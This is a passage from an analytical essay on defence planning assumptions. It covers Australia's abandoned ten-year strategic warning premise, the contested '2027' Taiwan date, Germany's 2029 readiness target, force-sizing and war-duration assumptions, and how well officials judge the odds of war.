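Recognising the threat at once would close this gap with no time to spare, and so would cutting the lead time from eight years to five. Otherwise, to get the ships in time on these figures, the government would have to order them by the end of year two, a year before it recognises the threat.

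The answer also depends on when the ten years start. The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* defines strategic warning time as the time an adversary would need to launch a major attack "once the adversary's intent to do so has been established". By that definition, the count starts after the three years of recognition, so ten years of warning would just cover two years of deciding and eight of building. If the ten years were counted from the start of the neighbour's build-up, the three-year gap would remain. A minister told that the country has "ten years' warning" therefore needs to ask what the ten years are counted from.

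### Where Australia's ten years came from

Australia based its defence planning on this premise for about half a century. Dibb and Brabin-Smith (2021), both former senior defence officials, trace it in *Deterrence through denial* to the *Strategic Basis* papers of the early 1970s, which gave the government secret policy guidance. The papers concluded that any country in the region would need many years to develop forces able to sustain major operations against Australia. The assumption of ten years of warning therefore depended much more on neighbours' capabilities, which change slowly, than on their intentions.

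The 1983 edition acknowledged that Australia's defences relied on warning time and on the government using that time to expand the forces, a posture that "is not without risks". According to Dibb and Brabin-Smith, some people in the system fundamentally distrusted the idea of "no threat for 10 years".

By the mid-1980s the civilian head of Australia's defence department and the chief of the defence force had spent 12 months failing to agree on what military capabilities the country needed. In an article republished by ADSO, an alliance of Australian ex-service organisations, Dibb recalls that they got stuck on "competing theological interpretations" of concepts such as warning time. Dibb carried out his own review in 1986, and the government based its 1987 White Paper, *The Defence of Australia*, on that review.

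The White Paper gave the public its first full explanation of warning time. An attacker would need ships, aircraft and transportable forces that no country in the region had. These were among the most expensive and sophisticated kinds of military equipment, so nobody could conceal buying them. Learning to use them in an assault on Australia would take many more years.

The premise also determined what Australia bought. Planners kept a force that could deal with the smaller attacks a neighbour might mount soon, along with enough equipment and skill to build a larger force later. Dibb and Brabin-Smith call this the "core force and expansion base". The Strategist's article *The 1987 defence white paper* uses the terms differently. It describes Dibb and the White Paper as replacing an older "core force concept" with a "force in being" for threats on the immediate horizon and an "expansion base"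 of vital capabilities to keep in service in case the worst happened.

Planning to expand forces once a threat appeared worked only if the country kept paying for things it did not yet need. An army that keeps one tank regiment also keeps instructors and mechanics who could train several more. If it disbands the regiment to save money, it will later need years to relearn those skills, on top of the time it takes to get new tanks.

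The Parliament of Australia's library records that Dibb recommended spending about 3 per cent of national output on defence and that the White Paper set a range of 2.6 to 3 per cent. Within two years, spending was below that range, at 2.3 per cent.

### How Australia gave up the premise

Kevin Rudd's government concluded in its 2009 White Paper that Australia might one day have to fight a major power. The Strategist's *The long arc of Australian defence strategy* says that "the warning clock had started to tick". The government planned a larger, mainly maritime force, called Force 2030, as a hedge and as a base for further expansion. If a ten-year warning period began in 2009, it ended in 2019, eleven years before the 2030 date in the force's name.

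Later governments did not keep to that judgement. Dibb and Brabin-Smith read the 2016 White Paper as implying that a major attack on Australian territory was unlikely for another 20 years. Around the same time, The Strategist's *Reflections on the Defence of Australia, 1987 (part 2)* argued that Australia was "now in warning time on a variety of fronts" and said that the concept had disappeared from the white papers. Thirty years after the 1987 White Paper, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Managing risk* (2017) was still asking what would make a government conclude that it should expand its forces.

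In July 2020 the Australian Department of Defence's update stated that a ten-year warning time was "no longer an appropriate basis for defence planning", because countries in the region had stronger forces and could deploy them faster. It said Australia could not count on having time to adjust gradually, including in its supplies of specialised munitions and fuel. Scott Morrison's government still thought a high-intensity war in the region was unlikely, though less so than in 2016.

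In the Australian Department of Defence's *Speech* (2020), the defence minister, Linda Reynolds, explained the change by saying that Australia's security had deteriorated in ways nobody could have predicted four years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the 2009 White Paper, which had already planned for a possible war with a major power. Still, her government was open about its decision. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, contrasted the decision with Britain's in the 1930s, when the Ten Year Rule was, in the historian Stephen Roskill's phrase, "quietly allowed to lapse".

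A new government then commissioned an independent review from Stephen Smith, a former defence minister, and Angus Houston, a former chief of the defence force. Their report, the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023), helps to explain how ten years of warning could shrink so far. They thought there was only a remote possibility that any power would contemplate invading Australia. But an adversary with long-range missiles, or one able to attack Australia's trade routes, could coerce the country without invading.

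The old estimate measured how long a neighbour would take to build an invasion force. Coercion requires less force, and a country may already have the means. If it does, only its intentions have to change, and Dibb and Brabin-Smith point out that this can happen relatively quickly. M then falls from a decade to perhaps months, and no purchasing system could respond in that time.

Smith and Houston replaced the ten-year window with three planning periods: 2023 to 2025 for the most urgent work, 2026 to 2030, and 2031 onwards. These are deadlines for Australia's own preparations, not estimates of when an enemy might act. The Australian Department of Defence's *2024 National Defence Strategy* (2024) reaffirmed that the ten-year window had gone. The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* noted that both main parties now agreed on this.

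The government repeated the point when it released its next strategy on 16 April 2026. In *Speech to the National Press Club*, the defence minister, Richard Marles (2026), listed distance, warning time and regional military superiority as old assumptions that were "no longer valid". In July the departing chief of the defence force, Admiral Johnston, said his force could not rely on a decade's warning and had to prepare more urgently for the worst case, according to a newspaper report quoted in MacroBusiness' *Breakthrough! Australia mentions "China"* (2026).

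Australia's preparations have been slower than these statements suggest. Defence planners had promised an improved version of the existing force by 2025. Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) found that the new strategy moves this date to between mid-2026 and mid-2028, without explanation. Only A$14 billion of the A$53 billion in extra capital investment falls in the first four years. The total defence budget for those years is less than 0.4 per cent higher than the 2024 strategy planned.

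Marles counts from 2022, when his government took office, and so gets larger increases of A$30 billion over four years and A$117 billion over ten. Both sets of figures can be right, since most of the increase could have come before 2026. Malcolm Davis of ASPI was more concerned with how quickly the money would produce usable forces than with the totals. He told Defense News in *Australia signals greater defense investment, but is urgency still lacking?* (2026) that Australia may have "one or two years to really get ready". The largest item in the plan, up to A$96 billion for nuclear-powered submarines, will not put any boats into service until the 2030s.

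The 2026 strategy also brings back a version of the expansion base. It calls for arms industries that can "support rapid force expansion in the event of a conflict", in a passage quoted by the Perth USAsia Centre. Planners in the 1980s expected expansion to begin on warning, years before any fighting, but they now expect factories to increase output when the fighting starts. The newer approach doesn't depend on seeing the threat early, but it leaves far less time to build a production line.

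### American and British versions

The United States adopted a similar premise as the Cold War ended. In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush said the country could manage with active forces about a quarter smaller by 1995. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy* of 1992 made "reconstitution" one of the four foundations of American strategy, alongside nuclear deterrence, forces stationed abroad and crisis response. If a rival on the scale of the Soviet Union began to emerge, the armed forces would not only call up reserves but also form, train and equip new units, and industry would resume large-scale production.

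Much like Australian planners before them, American planners reasoned that a new global rival would need years to build its forces and could hardly hide them. In 1993 the Clinton administration shifted its focus to regional wars, and reconstitution became less prominent. No such rival appeared in the 1990s, so nobody found out whether the United States could have rebuilt in time.

Britain's case is more disputed. The *National Security Strategy* of October 2010 said that Britain did not currently face a conventional threat of attack on its territory by a hostile power. The accompanying *Strategic Defence and Security Review* set out a smaller "Future Force 2020", which could send about 30,000 people on one large operation, for a limited time and "with sufficient warning". By the next review, in November 2015, Russia had seized Crimea. The government acknowledged that threats from other states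 were growing and planned to be able to send about 50,000 people by 2025.

The strategist Andrew Dorman argued in *The New 'Ten Year Rule' and the Defence 'Commentariat'* that Britain's 2010 defence review amounted to a new ten-year rule. In his account, it reorganised the forces for conflicts after 2020 and assumed that Britain would enter no new ones before then. He thought this had some justification, because no major military threat was close and the public finances were poor. He was more critical of the government's plans in 2015, when ministers called the dangers immediate but responded with army brigades and aircraft carriers that would not be ready for another decade. In his view, the government was accepting a "window of vulnerability" and hoping that nobody would exploit it.

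The comparison with 1919 is loose, because neither review contained an instruction to assume peace and both provided for operations abroad. A distant delivery date is also weak evidence of complacency, because a government that takes a threat seriously still has to wait for what it orders. Dorman's better evidence is that the target was ten years away in 2010 and again in 2015, as it would be under a rolling assumption, even though the government itself said that the world had become more dangerous in between.

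### From warning to action

Australia's record suggests that noticing a build-up is easier than agreeing on what it means. One government judged in 2009 that the warning period had begun, and another implied in 2016 that the country had two decades. The American political scientist Richard Betts, whose work Dibb and Brabin-Smith summarise, thinks this is the usual pattern. In his view, somebody in the government has normally raised an alarm before a surprise attack, and the main problem is that leaders do not believe the intelligence or do not react to it fast enough.

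Ministers have some reason to doubt such alarms. Dibb and Brabin-Smith warn that analysts and defence planners tend to overestimate what a potential enemy can do and how freely it can choose. A minister who has heard several exaggerated warnings may reasonably ask for more evidence, but each year spent collecting it adds a year to R.

Adversaries can also hide the early part of a build-up. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force, but the Lexington Institute describes how it used glider clubs to prepare future pilots and tested banned weapons at secret sites in the Soviet Union. Its army of 100,000 men trained so that it could expand quickly. The 1987 White Paper was probably right that nobody can conceal a finished invasion fleet. But Germany had concealed an expansion base of its own, so it needed less time once it began to rearm openly.

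Leaders who accept a warning may still delay. Betts says that they often do so because they fear a military response will make a crisis worse and war more likely, and rarely because they are stupid or negligent. Sometimes their fear is justified. British ministers had a similar worry between 1932 and 1934, when they did not want to rearm during disarmament talks.

Cost also causes delay, sometimes after a government has formally decided to act. Smith and Houston found that between the 2020 update and the start of their review, governments had announced measures costing more than A$42 billion over the decade without adding anything to the defence budget to pay for them. Any measure of D should therefore run until the money arrives, because a shipyard cannot start work without it.

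Lead times measured in a quiet year can also be badly wrong in an emergency. Marles said Australia had begun making missiles again for the first time since the early 1970s. Officials first adopted the idea of a long warning time in that same period, so for about fifty years Australia planned to expand its forces once warned of a threat, but had no missile factory of its own. It could buy missiles abroad, but other countries are likely to want them at the same time. Defense News reported in April 2026 that current wars had drained Western stocks of air-defence interceptors, just as Australia was making a medium-range system a priority.

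People are as hard to replace as factories. Smith and Houston found that both the armed forces and the department's civilian staff were below strength, and contractors had become the largest part of the defence workforce.

Britain has tested this link on a small scale. In its 2010 review the government scrapped the Nimrod MRA4, a new maritime patrol aircraft, before it entered service. The air force preserved some crews' skills by sending them to fly with allies. In 2015 the government decided to buy nine American P-8A Poseidons, and the first reached Britain in 2020. Britain therefore waited about five years for an aircraft that was already in production, even though it had partly trained crews, and it had no maritime patrol aircraft of its own for most of a decade.

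### The case for waiting

Defenders of small standing forces reply that forces bought too early go out of date. The Soviet Union built thousands of fighters and bombers in the mid-1930s, and many were obsolete when Germany invaded in 1941. If a navy buys a frigate with a 30-year service life and the threat appears 25 years later, the navy will have paid to crew and maintain the ship for those 25 years and will go to war in one that is nearly worn out.

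Recent wars support this reply. Marles observed that cheap one-way drones can now overwhelm air defences costing billions. His government plans to spend A$12 billion to A$15 billion over the decade on autonomous systems such as the Ghost Bat aircraft and the Ghost Shark submarine. If Australia had bought its whole force for 2030 soon after the 2009 White Paper, it would have bought few such systems and would have less money for them now.

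By the same reasoning, Australia's original premise looks sound for its first few decades. No country in the region could have mounted a major attack in the 1970s or 1980s, and a large force bought then would have worn out long before China's build-up. Defence Connect's *Did we really ‘lose’ our 10-year warning time?* asks whether Australia lost its warning time or wasted it. Up to 2009 there was little to waste, because the warning period had not begun. The government's planning between 2009 and 2020 is harder to defend, because it had a warning in its own White Paper and then stopped planning around it.

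The argument about obsolescence is also stronger for some purchases than for others. Drones and their software go out of date within a few years, and a working factory can make new ones in months, so a government loses little by waiting. A submarine and the shipyard that builds it stay useful for decades but take longer to build than almost anything else, so a government that wants submarines in time has to begin before any warning comes. Marles expects workers to cut steel for the first Australian-built nuclear-powered submarine by the end of this decade, about twenty years after the 2009 White Paper.

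## Assuming when a war will come, how many wars and how long

Some governments plan for war in a specific year instead of counting on a long warning. From 1934, for example, the British Chiefs of Staff planned for war in 1939.

Assuming a date for war changes what a defence ministry can usefully buy. A navy that decides in 2024 to plan for war in 2027 can count only on purchases that arrive within three years, such as repairs, spare parts, ammunition and small drones. Most new warships would arrive too late. A near date therefore tends to move money from the forces a country will have later to the ones it has now.

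The named year may be the one by which a rival's leader has told his forces to be capable of an attack, or by which foreign analysts estimate that they will be. Neither the order nor the estimate means that he has decided to attack.

### Where the year 2027 came from

In October 2020, Chinese leader Xi Jinping publicly set his armed forces a "centennial military building goal" for 2027, according to ANI's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026). The People's Liberation Army (PLA) turns 100 in 2027.

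Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, made the date famous. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2021, Senator Dan Sullivan listed recent Chinese actions, including a border conflict with India and an economic embargo against Australia. He asked how they affected Davidson's "timeline" for a conflict over Taiwan. Davidson replied that he thought the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

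He cited as evidence the number of ships, aircraft and rockets China had fielded, its improvements to them, and the conduct Sullivan had listed. His answer did not mention 2027, an order from Xi or a plan to invade. A few days earlier he had given a slightly different figure, warning that the United States had about five years left to deter China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pacific commander warns China could move to take Taiwan* (2021).

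Journalists turned Davidson's answer into different claims. Taipei Times (2021) reported him as saying that China could invade Taiwan within six years. Yang (2026), in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, wrote that he said China wanted to be ready to invade within that time. She adds that the idea of Chinese action in 2027 became known as the "Davidson window".

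In a February 2023 interview, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. Burns thought that Xi and his commanders doubted whether they could succeed, and that the risk would probably grow later in the decade and into the next. If so, there was no particular reason to expect the danger to peak in 2027.

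China has never publicly confirmed the order, but the Pentagon continued to measure the PLA against it. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress concluded that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’* (2025). *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes the date as a deadline for developing capability, which China was still pursuing despite purges of its military leadership.

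### What American intelligence said in 2026

In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no "fixed timeline for achieving unification". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that this contradicted a widespread interpretation of Burns's statement. The judgement is consistent with the statement itself and with the Pentagon's judgement, which concerned China's capabilities rather than its plans. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, that China was building a force to be able to seize Taiwan but probably preferred unification short of conflict.

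The new judgement still attracted criticism. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) pointed out that the public version did not explain its reasoning, and The Washington Times (2026) quoted China specialists who thought the judgement was wrong. Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that intentions "can change in a New York second". He thought policymakers should watch where China was putting its money and materials.

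By October American officials had gone further and considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on four unnamed sources. The officials gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that once had seven. Beijing also wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which might bring in a friendlier government.

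Xi had not withdrawn the 2027 goal, and the officials did not think the danger had passed. One said that 2028 could become "pretty sporty" if Taiwan's governing party won again. That warning is more useful than a year alone because it ties a higher risk to an event everyone will be able to observe.

### Money tied to 2027

Davidson was also asking the same committee for money. Shortly before asking about his timeline, Sullivan asked whether he needed all $4.6 billion of the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a programme to strengthen American forces in the region, and Davidson said yes. China accused him of hyping the threat to raise American defence spending. But Congress had created the programme the previous year, so his six-year warning could at most have helped protect it.

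The US Navy adopted the date more explicitly. In September 2024 its chief, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, published a plan to raise readiness for a possible conflict with China by 2027 and improve the fleet's long-term advantage (U.S. Navy, *Chief of Naval Operations releases Navigation Plan for America's Warfighting Navy*, 2024). She wanted 80 per cent of the force to be ready to deploy quickly in a crisis. Seapower, a naval magazine, reports that she chose 2027 because of Xi's instruction to his forces, and that she kept a clock in her office counting down to 1 January 2027.

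USNI News' *CNO Franchetti War Plan Preparing Navy for Pacific Conflict by 2027* (2024) describes flat budgets and a fleet that was not growing, despite the 2027 deadline. Franchetti's priorities in the article include reducing maintenance backlogs and improving recruitment, which were sensible choices for a three-year deadline. She expected to be in charge into 2027, but the Trump administration dismissed her in February 2025.

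Taiwan is the clearest case of a government citing 2027 to ask for money. On 26 November 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about US$40 billion. TVBS News' *Taiwan to invest NT$1.25 trillion in defense upgrades* (2025) reports him as saying that Beijing aimed to complete its preparations for a possible forced unification by 2027. The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan President* quotes him as saying that Beijing aimed to achieve "armed unification" by then. Only the TVBS report keeps the distinction between preparing to attack and attacking.

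*Taiwan plans extra $40 billion defense budget to deter China* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that Lai wanted his own forces to reach a "high level" of readiness by 2027. But he did not control the legislature. In March, Taipei Times (2026) reported that opposition parties had blocked the budget proposal for more than three months and offered alternatives worth less than a third as much.

In May lawmakers passed a version capped at NT$780 billion, which covered only American weapons. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan passes U.S. arms bill with spending ceiling of US$24.8 billion* (2026) reports that the funding runs until 2033 and that lawmakers must approve each year's share. They will also review the purchases after Washington sends formal offers for specific weapons. In August they passed a separate bill for Taiwanese-made drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with a NT$240 billion cap that they can raise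 later, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026).

Together the two caps come to about four-fifths of what Lai requested, so the date may have helped him get money, though not quickly. The ordinary budget for 2026 passed only on 14 August, nearly eight months late, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan lawmakers pass 2026 budget after record delay* (2026) reported. Lai then announced defence spending of NT$1,122.5 billion for 2027, the first time it would exceed NT$1 trillion, according to Adnkronos' *Taiwan, President Lai announces record defense spending of $35.2 billion in 2027* (2026). On 3 September his cabinet asked for a further NT$607.6 billion, including NT$145.7 billion that lawmakers had already rejected, as Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026) reported. Little of what this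 money buys can be in service by the start of 2027.

### 2029 and Russia

Germany's target of being ready for war by 2029 began as a range. In November 2023 Christian Mölling and Torben Schütz of the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that Russia would need six to ten years to rebuild its army once intense fighting in Ukraine stopped. In January 2024 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* that his experts thought a Russian attack on a NATO country might be possible in five to eight years, which meant between 2029 and 2032. That June he told the German parliament that the country had to be ready for war by 2029. Choosing the earliest year in the range was reasonable for a cautious planner, but listeners who heard only "2029" could easily mistake it for the most likely year.

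The estimate rested on Russian production and recruitment. Germany's top military officer, General Carsten Breuer, told the BBC in mid-2025 that Russia was producing about 1,500 main battle tanks a year and had made four million artillery shells in 2024. Some of this equipment was going into storage and new units instead of to Ukraine. However, many of the tanks were refurbished Soviet vehicles, and the supply of old hulls is limited. Breuer also said that he could not rule out an attack before 2029.

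Denmark's military intelligence service estimated in February 2025 that if the war in Ukraine stopped or froze, Russia could fight a local war against one neighbour after about six months, a regional war around the Baltic after about two years, and a large-scale war in Europe after about five. The last estimate assumed that the United States stayed out and that NATO did not rearm at the same pace. Because these periods begin only when the war in Ukraine stops or freezes, continued fighting there pushes the estimated dates back, which does not happen when planners assume a fixed year such as 2029.

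In March 2025 Germany amended its constitution to pay for rearmament. Its "debt brake" had limited federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of national output a year, apart from adjustments for the economic cycle. Defence spending above 1 per cent of output no longer counts towards that limit. Output is about €4.3 trillion, so the first €43 billion of defence spending still falls under the ordinary rules, and a defence budget of €100 billion would let the government borrow about €57 billion outside the limit.

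The amendment contains no target year, and the 2029 date was only one reason for it. German leaders were at least as worried that the Trump administration might stop protecting Europe. The government's 2025 financial plan then raised the regular defence budget from about €62 billion that year to about €153 billion in 2029. German financial plans normally cover five years, so this one would have ended in 2029 whether or not it was built around the threat.

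The link to procurement is firmer. In May 2025 Breuer signed a directive, which Reuters saw, ordering that the armed forces be fully equipped by 2029. He gave priority to air defence, long-range strikes, electronic warfare and larger ammunition stocks. Suppliers cannot meet that date for everything. The 20 additional Eurofighter combat aircraft that Germany ordered in October 2025 may be a good purchase, but they are due between 2031 and 2034, too late to contribute to readiness in 2029.

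The European Union chose 2030. In March 2025 the European Commission published a white paper called *Readiness 2030*, along with a plan to mobilise up to €800 billion for defence. Only €150 billion of this was a definite EU fund, for loans to member states under a scheme called SAFE. The other €650 billion was an estimate of what governments might raise and spend themselves if they all used a temporary exemption from EU deficit rules, worth up to 1.5 per cent of national output a year for four years.

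The Commission set 2030 as a deadline for European preparations but did not predict an attack that year. Its October 2025 roadmap also set earlier targets, including a working drone-defence network and joint purchasing for at least 40 per cent of defence procurement, both by the end of 2027. Governments could generally use SAFE loans for purchases they made alone only if they signed the contracts by 30 May 2026. This gave defence ministries a reason to order quickly and to choose equipment that manufacturers already had on sale.

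### How many wars at once

Alongside an assumed date for war, planners use a force-sizing assumption to decide how large their forces should be. The best-known example is the American two-war standard, which the defence secretary Les Aspin set in the *Bottom-Up Review* of 1993. His planners used two illustrative wars, an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea, and assumed that they would begin at almost the same time.

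Aspin could plan for two wars at once without believing they were likely. If the United States could fight only one war, a second aggressor might attack once American forces were busy with the first. A two-war force was meant to deter such an attack and to provide a reserve in case a stronger enemy appeared. Aspin had considered a cheaper option, in which American forces would win one war while holding off the enemy in the other, then move to win the second. He dropped it after critics argued that it would worry allies and encourage enemies.

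The standard then justified a force of ten active army divisions, twelve aircraft carriers (including one in reserve) and twenty fighter wings. The services could also use it to argue against cuts, because anyone who wanted to remove a division had to explain which war the country could no longer win.

From 2003 the United States fought two wars at once, in Iraq and Afghanistan, as the standard had assumed. But planners had imagined short campaigns against regular armies, and these were long counter-insurgencies, so the army had to extend tours of duty and rely heavily on reservists.

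Later administrations weakened the requirement for the second war. Under the Obama administration's 2012 guidance, American forces had to defeat one aggressor while denying a second its aims or inflicting unacceptable harm on it. In a larger change, the 2018 *National Defense Strategy* required a fully mobilised force to defeat aggression by a major power while deterring opportunistic aggression elsewhere. The likely opponent in the main war was now China or Russia, so a force built for one war might need more money and better weapons than the old force built for two.

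The weakness of this standard is that it depends on deterrence in the second region while the best American forces are fighting in the first. In 2024 a bipartisan commission created by Congress concluded that the United States should size its forces for simultaneous conflicts in several theatres. It also wanted allies to contribute more, because the United States could not meet that requirement alone.

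In its *National Defense Strategy* of January 2026, the Pentagon accepts that several adversaries might act at once, either together or because one sees an opportunity. It plans to rely on allies if that happens, so that American forces can prioritise defending the homeland and deterring China while Europeans take primary responsibility for their own conventional defence, with more limited American support.

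The American plan therefore depends on when European forces are ready. If Germany is not ready until 2032, a war over Taiwan before then could leave the United States with a gap in Europe or force it to divert forces from Asia. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, suggested in 2025 that before attacking Taiwan, Xi would ask Russia to keep NATO busy. He was speculating, but a force sized for one war would handle that case worst.

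### How long the war will last

Planners also assume how long a war will last, often without stating it prominently, and this determines how much ammunition they store. Suppose an army fires C shells a day, receives P a day from its factories, and starts with a stock of S. If it fires faster than its factories produce, its stock will last this many days:

S ÷ (C − P)

In a hypothetical example, an army that fires 6,000 shells a day, receives 1,000 a day and has 150,000 in stock can fight for 30 days. To fight for a year at the same rate, it would need a stock of about 1.8 million. Alternatively, it could raise production to 6,000 a day within the first month, but only if it already had the machine tools, explosives and trained workers.

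Governments that assume a short war save money on shells and on keeping spare factories idle. This assumption was attractive after the Cold War, when European armies mostly fought small expeditionary campaigns. Ammunition also deteriorates in storage, and few voters notice when stocks are low. NATO's usual planning benchmark was enough ammunition for about 30 days of intense combat, but several members held much less. Alex Vershinin, a retired American officer writing for the British defence institute RUSI in 2022, reported that in a recent war game British forces used up the country's stocks of critical ammunition in eight days.

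Russia also assumed a short war in 2022. Burns told CBS News that Vladimir Putin had planned to seize Kyiv within days because he believed that Ukraine was weak and divided and that he had modernised his army enough to win quickly. Putin was wrong, and both sides then needed ammunition for a war of several years.

Ukraine's defence minister told EU governments in March 2023 that his forces were firing about 110,000 standard NATO 155-millimetre shells a month, and asked for 250,000. The United States had been making about 14,000 a month before the war. At Ukraine's rate of fire, a month of American production would have lasted less than four days. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said the waiting time for large-calibre ammunition had risen from 12 months to 28.

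Production then grew, but more slowly than governments had promised. In March 2023 the EU pledged a million shells to Ukraine within a year and delivered a little over half by the deadline. The United States set a goal of making 100,000 a month by October 2025 and was making about 40,000 a month that year. NATO intelligence estimates that CNN reported in March 2024 put Russian output at about 250,000 a month, or three million a year. The United States and Europe together could then make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. Breuer's later figure of four million Russian shells in 2024 is higher, which may reflect growth or a different way of counting.

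The war in Ukraine is a stronger argument for keeping production lines open than for having every country store years of shells, because a factory can keep producing after the first stockpile is gone and can sometimes change what it makes. By early 2025, researchers at RUSI estimated that drones accounted for roughly two-thirds of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. A ministry that had spent its whole budget on shells in 2021 would have lacked the weapon that became most important.

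The same problem exists in the Pacific, where the weapons are fewer and more expensive. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2023 that the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision missiles in less than a week of war over Taiwan. Taiwan would also be harder to resupply than Ukraine because it is an island. *Legislature passes defense budget bill* (Chin, 2026) reports that when lawmakers left domestic production out of the May 2026 arms bill, Chen Kuan-ting of the governing party asked how Taiwan would maintain its ammunition supply under a blockade.

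American officials think China learned a different lesson from Ukraine and the 2026 war in Iran. One told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that China had concluded it must move fast once an invasion begins and avoid a long fight. Taiwan therefore has to prepare for a sudden attack as well as a long siege, and the two kinds of preparation compete for money. Missiles that can sink landing ships in the first week are most useful against a sudden attack, while stored fuel and local factories matter more in a siege.

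### Arguments for and against naming a year

A date helps officials make decisions they would otherwise postpone. A ministry told to "be ready by 2029", rather than just to "improve readiness", has a reason to cancel a peacetime procedure or to choose an available weapon over a better one that will take ten years. The date also lets legislators check progress before the year arrives.

Setting a date for a possible war can also help suppliers expand together. An artillery shell needs a steel body, a fuse, explosive filling and propellant, and a delay in any of them holds up the finished round. The companies that make these parts will expand together only if they all expect large orders at about the same time. The German arms maker Rheinmetall began building a shell factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025, planning to reach 350,000 shells a year by 2027. A large multi-year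 contract from the German government probably mattered more to the company than any speech about 2029. A date without orders, such as the one Franchetti gave a navy with a flat budget, gives suppliers much less reason to expand.

Critics worry that forces will peak too early. A navy can raise readiness for one year by postponing major refits and keeping experienced sailors at sea, but the ships will then need longer repairs and some of the sailors will resign. If Burns was right that the danger grows through the decade and beyond, a navy that is at its best in 2027 and worn out in 2030 will be weaker when the danger is greater. Planners can reduce this problem by treating 2027 as the start of a period of readiness, as Franchetti tried to do by pairing her deadline with a long-term aim. But the navy had no extra money, so whatever it spent on urgent repairs it could not spend on new ships.

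Long-term research is vulnerable for the same reason, since a project that will produce a weapon in 2038 contributes nothing to a 2027 target. Total spending does not show that the United States neglected such research. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing rose from about $107 billion in 2021 to more than $140 billion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. But that total includes late-stage development of nearly finished weapons, so it could grow while the earliest research stagnated.

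The best-documented problem with the 2027 date is that people confuse capability with intent. Sadler replies that planners should focus on capability anyway, because a leader can change his mind faster than a defence ministry can build anything. This is a good argument for preparing but a weaker one for choosing a particular year, because China's forces will not suddenly become capable on one date, and Xi's own commanders may disagree about whether they have met his goal.

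A published date can also influence the rival. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, Germany's chief of the general staff, argued that Germany should fight before Russia completed a large rearmament programme, which he feared would happen within two or three years. A Russian leader who believes that Europe will be much stronger in 2030 could likewise see a reason to attack in 2028. Supporters of a date answer that the rearmament is visible with or without an announced year, and that Europe would be less safe if it stayed weak. Both points are fair, but they support strengthening the weakest defences first, so that Russia has less reason to attack before the deadline. Breuer allowed for this risk when he said that his forces also had to be able to fight immediately.

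If 2027 passes without an invasion, some people will say the warnings deterred China, and others that the threat was never real. An uneventful year is consistent with both explanations, and with a delay caused by Xi's purges. If officials then move the date to 2028 and later to 2030, the threat will always be a year or two away, and departments will have no reason to stop emergency purchases or start slower projects. Taiwan's lawmakers will face the question of how to interpret a year without an invasion each time they vote on their special arms budget, which requires annual approval until 2033.

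## What a wrong assumption costs

Critics of fixed planning assumptions point out that nobody knows when a war will come. They argue that a country usually loses far more by being unready for a war than by preparing for one that never happens. They also object that an order to "assume no major war" leaves out both the odds and these losses, and that departments often keep following it after the reasons for it have gone. Each of these claims has some merit, but weighing the odds against the losses does not always favour preparing.

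### How well officials judge the odds

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses the largest test of officials' judgement. In it, 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners made more than 60,000 probability estimates while attending four advanced military education programmes. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time.

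Most questions concerned facts that the researchers could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. People also put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so the results describe first impressions rather than completed staff analysis. Earlier studies of real intelligence forecasts reached different conclusions. One found that 1,514 Canadian forecasts about the Middle East were too cautious, while another found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and later improved.

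How far ahead experts can forecast depends on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) revisited forecasters' estimates from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

The long peace between the great powers does not settle the odds of war either. If the chance of a war between them had been 2 per cent in every year since 1945, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Current forecasts are close to that rate. In an exercise by Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, one member noted that the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a 10 per cent chance of a war between the United States and China by 2035, and about the same for Russia and NATO. If the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19 per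 cent, or roughly 2 per cent a year. They probably are not, and if one war made the other more likely, the figure would be lower. Four of the group's forecasters gave chances of a third world war ranging from 10 to 40 per cent.

### What the odds imply for a budget

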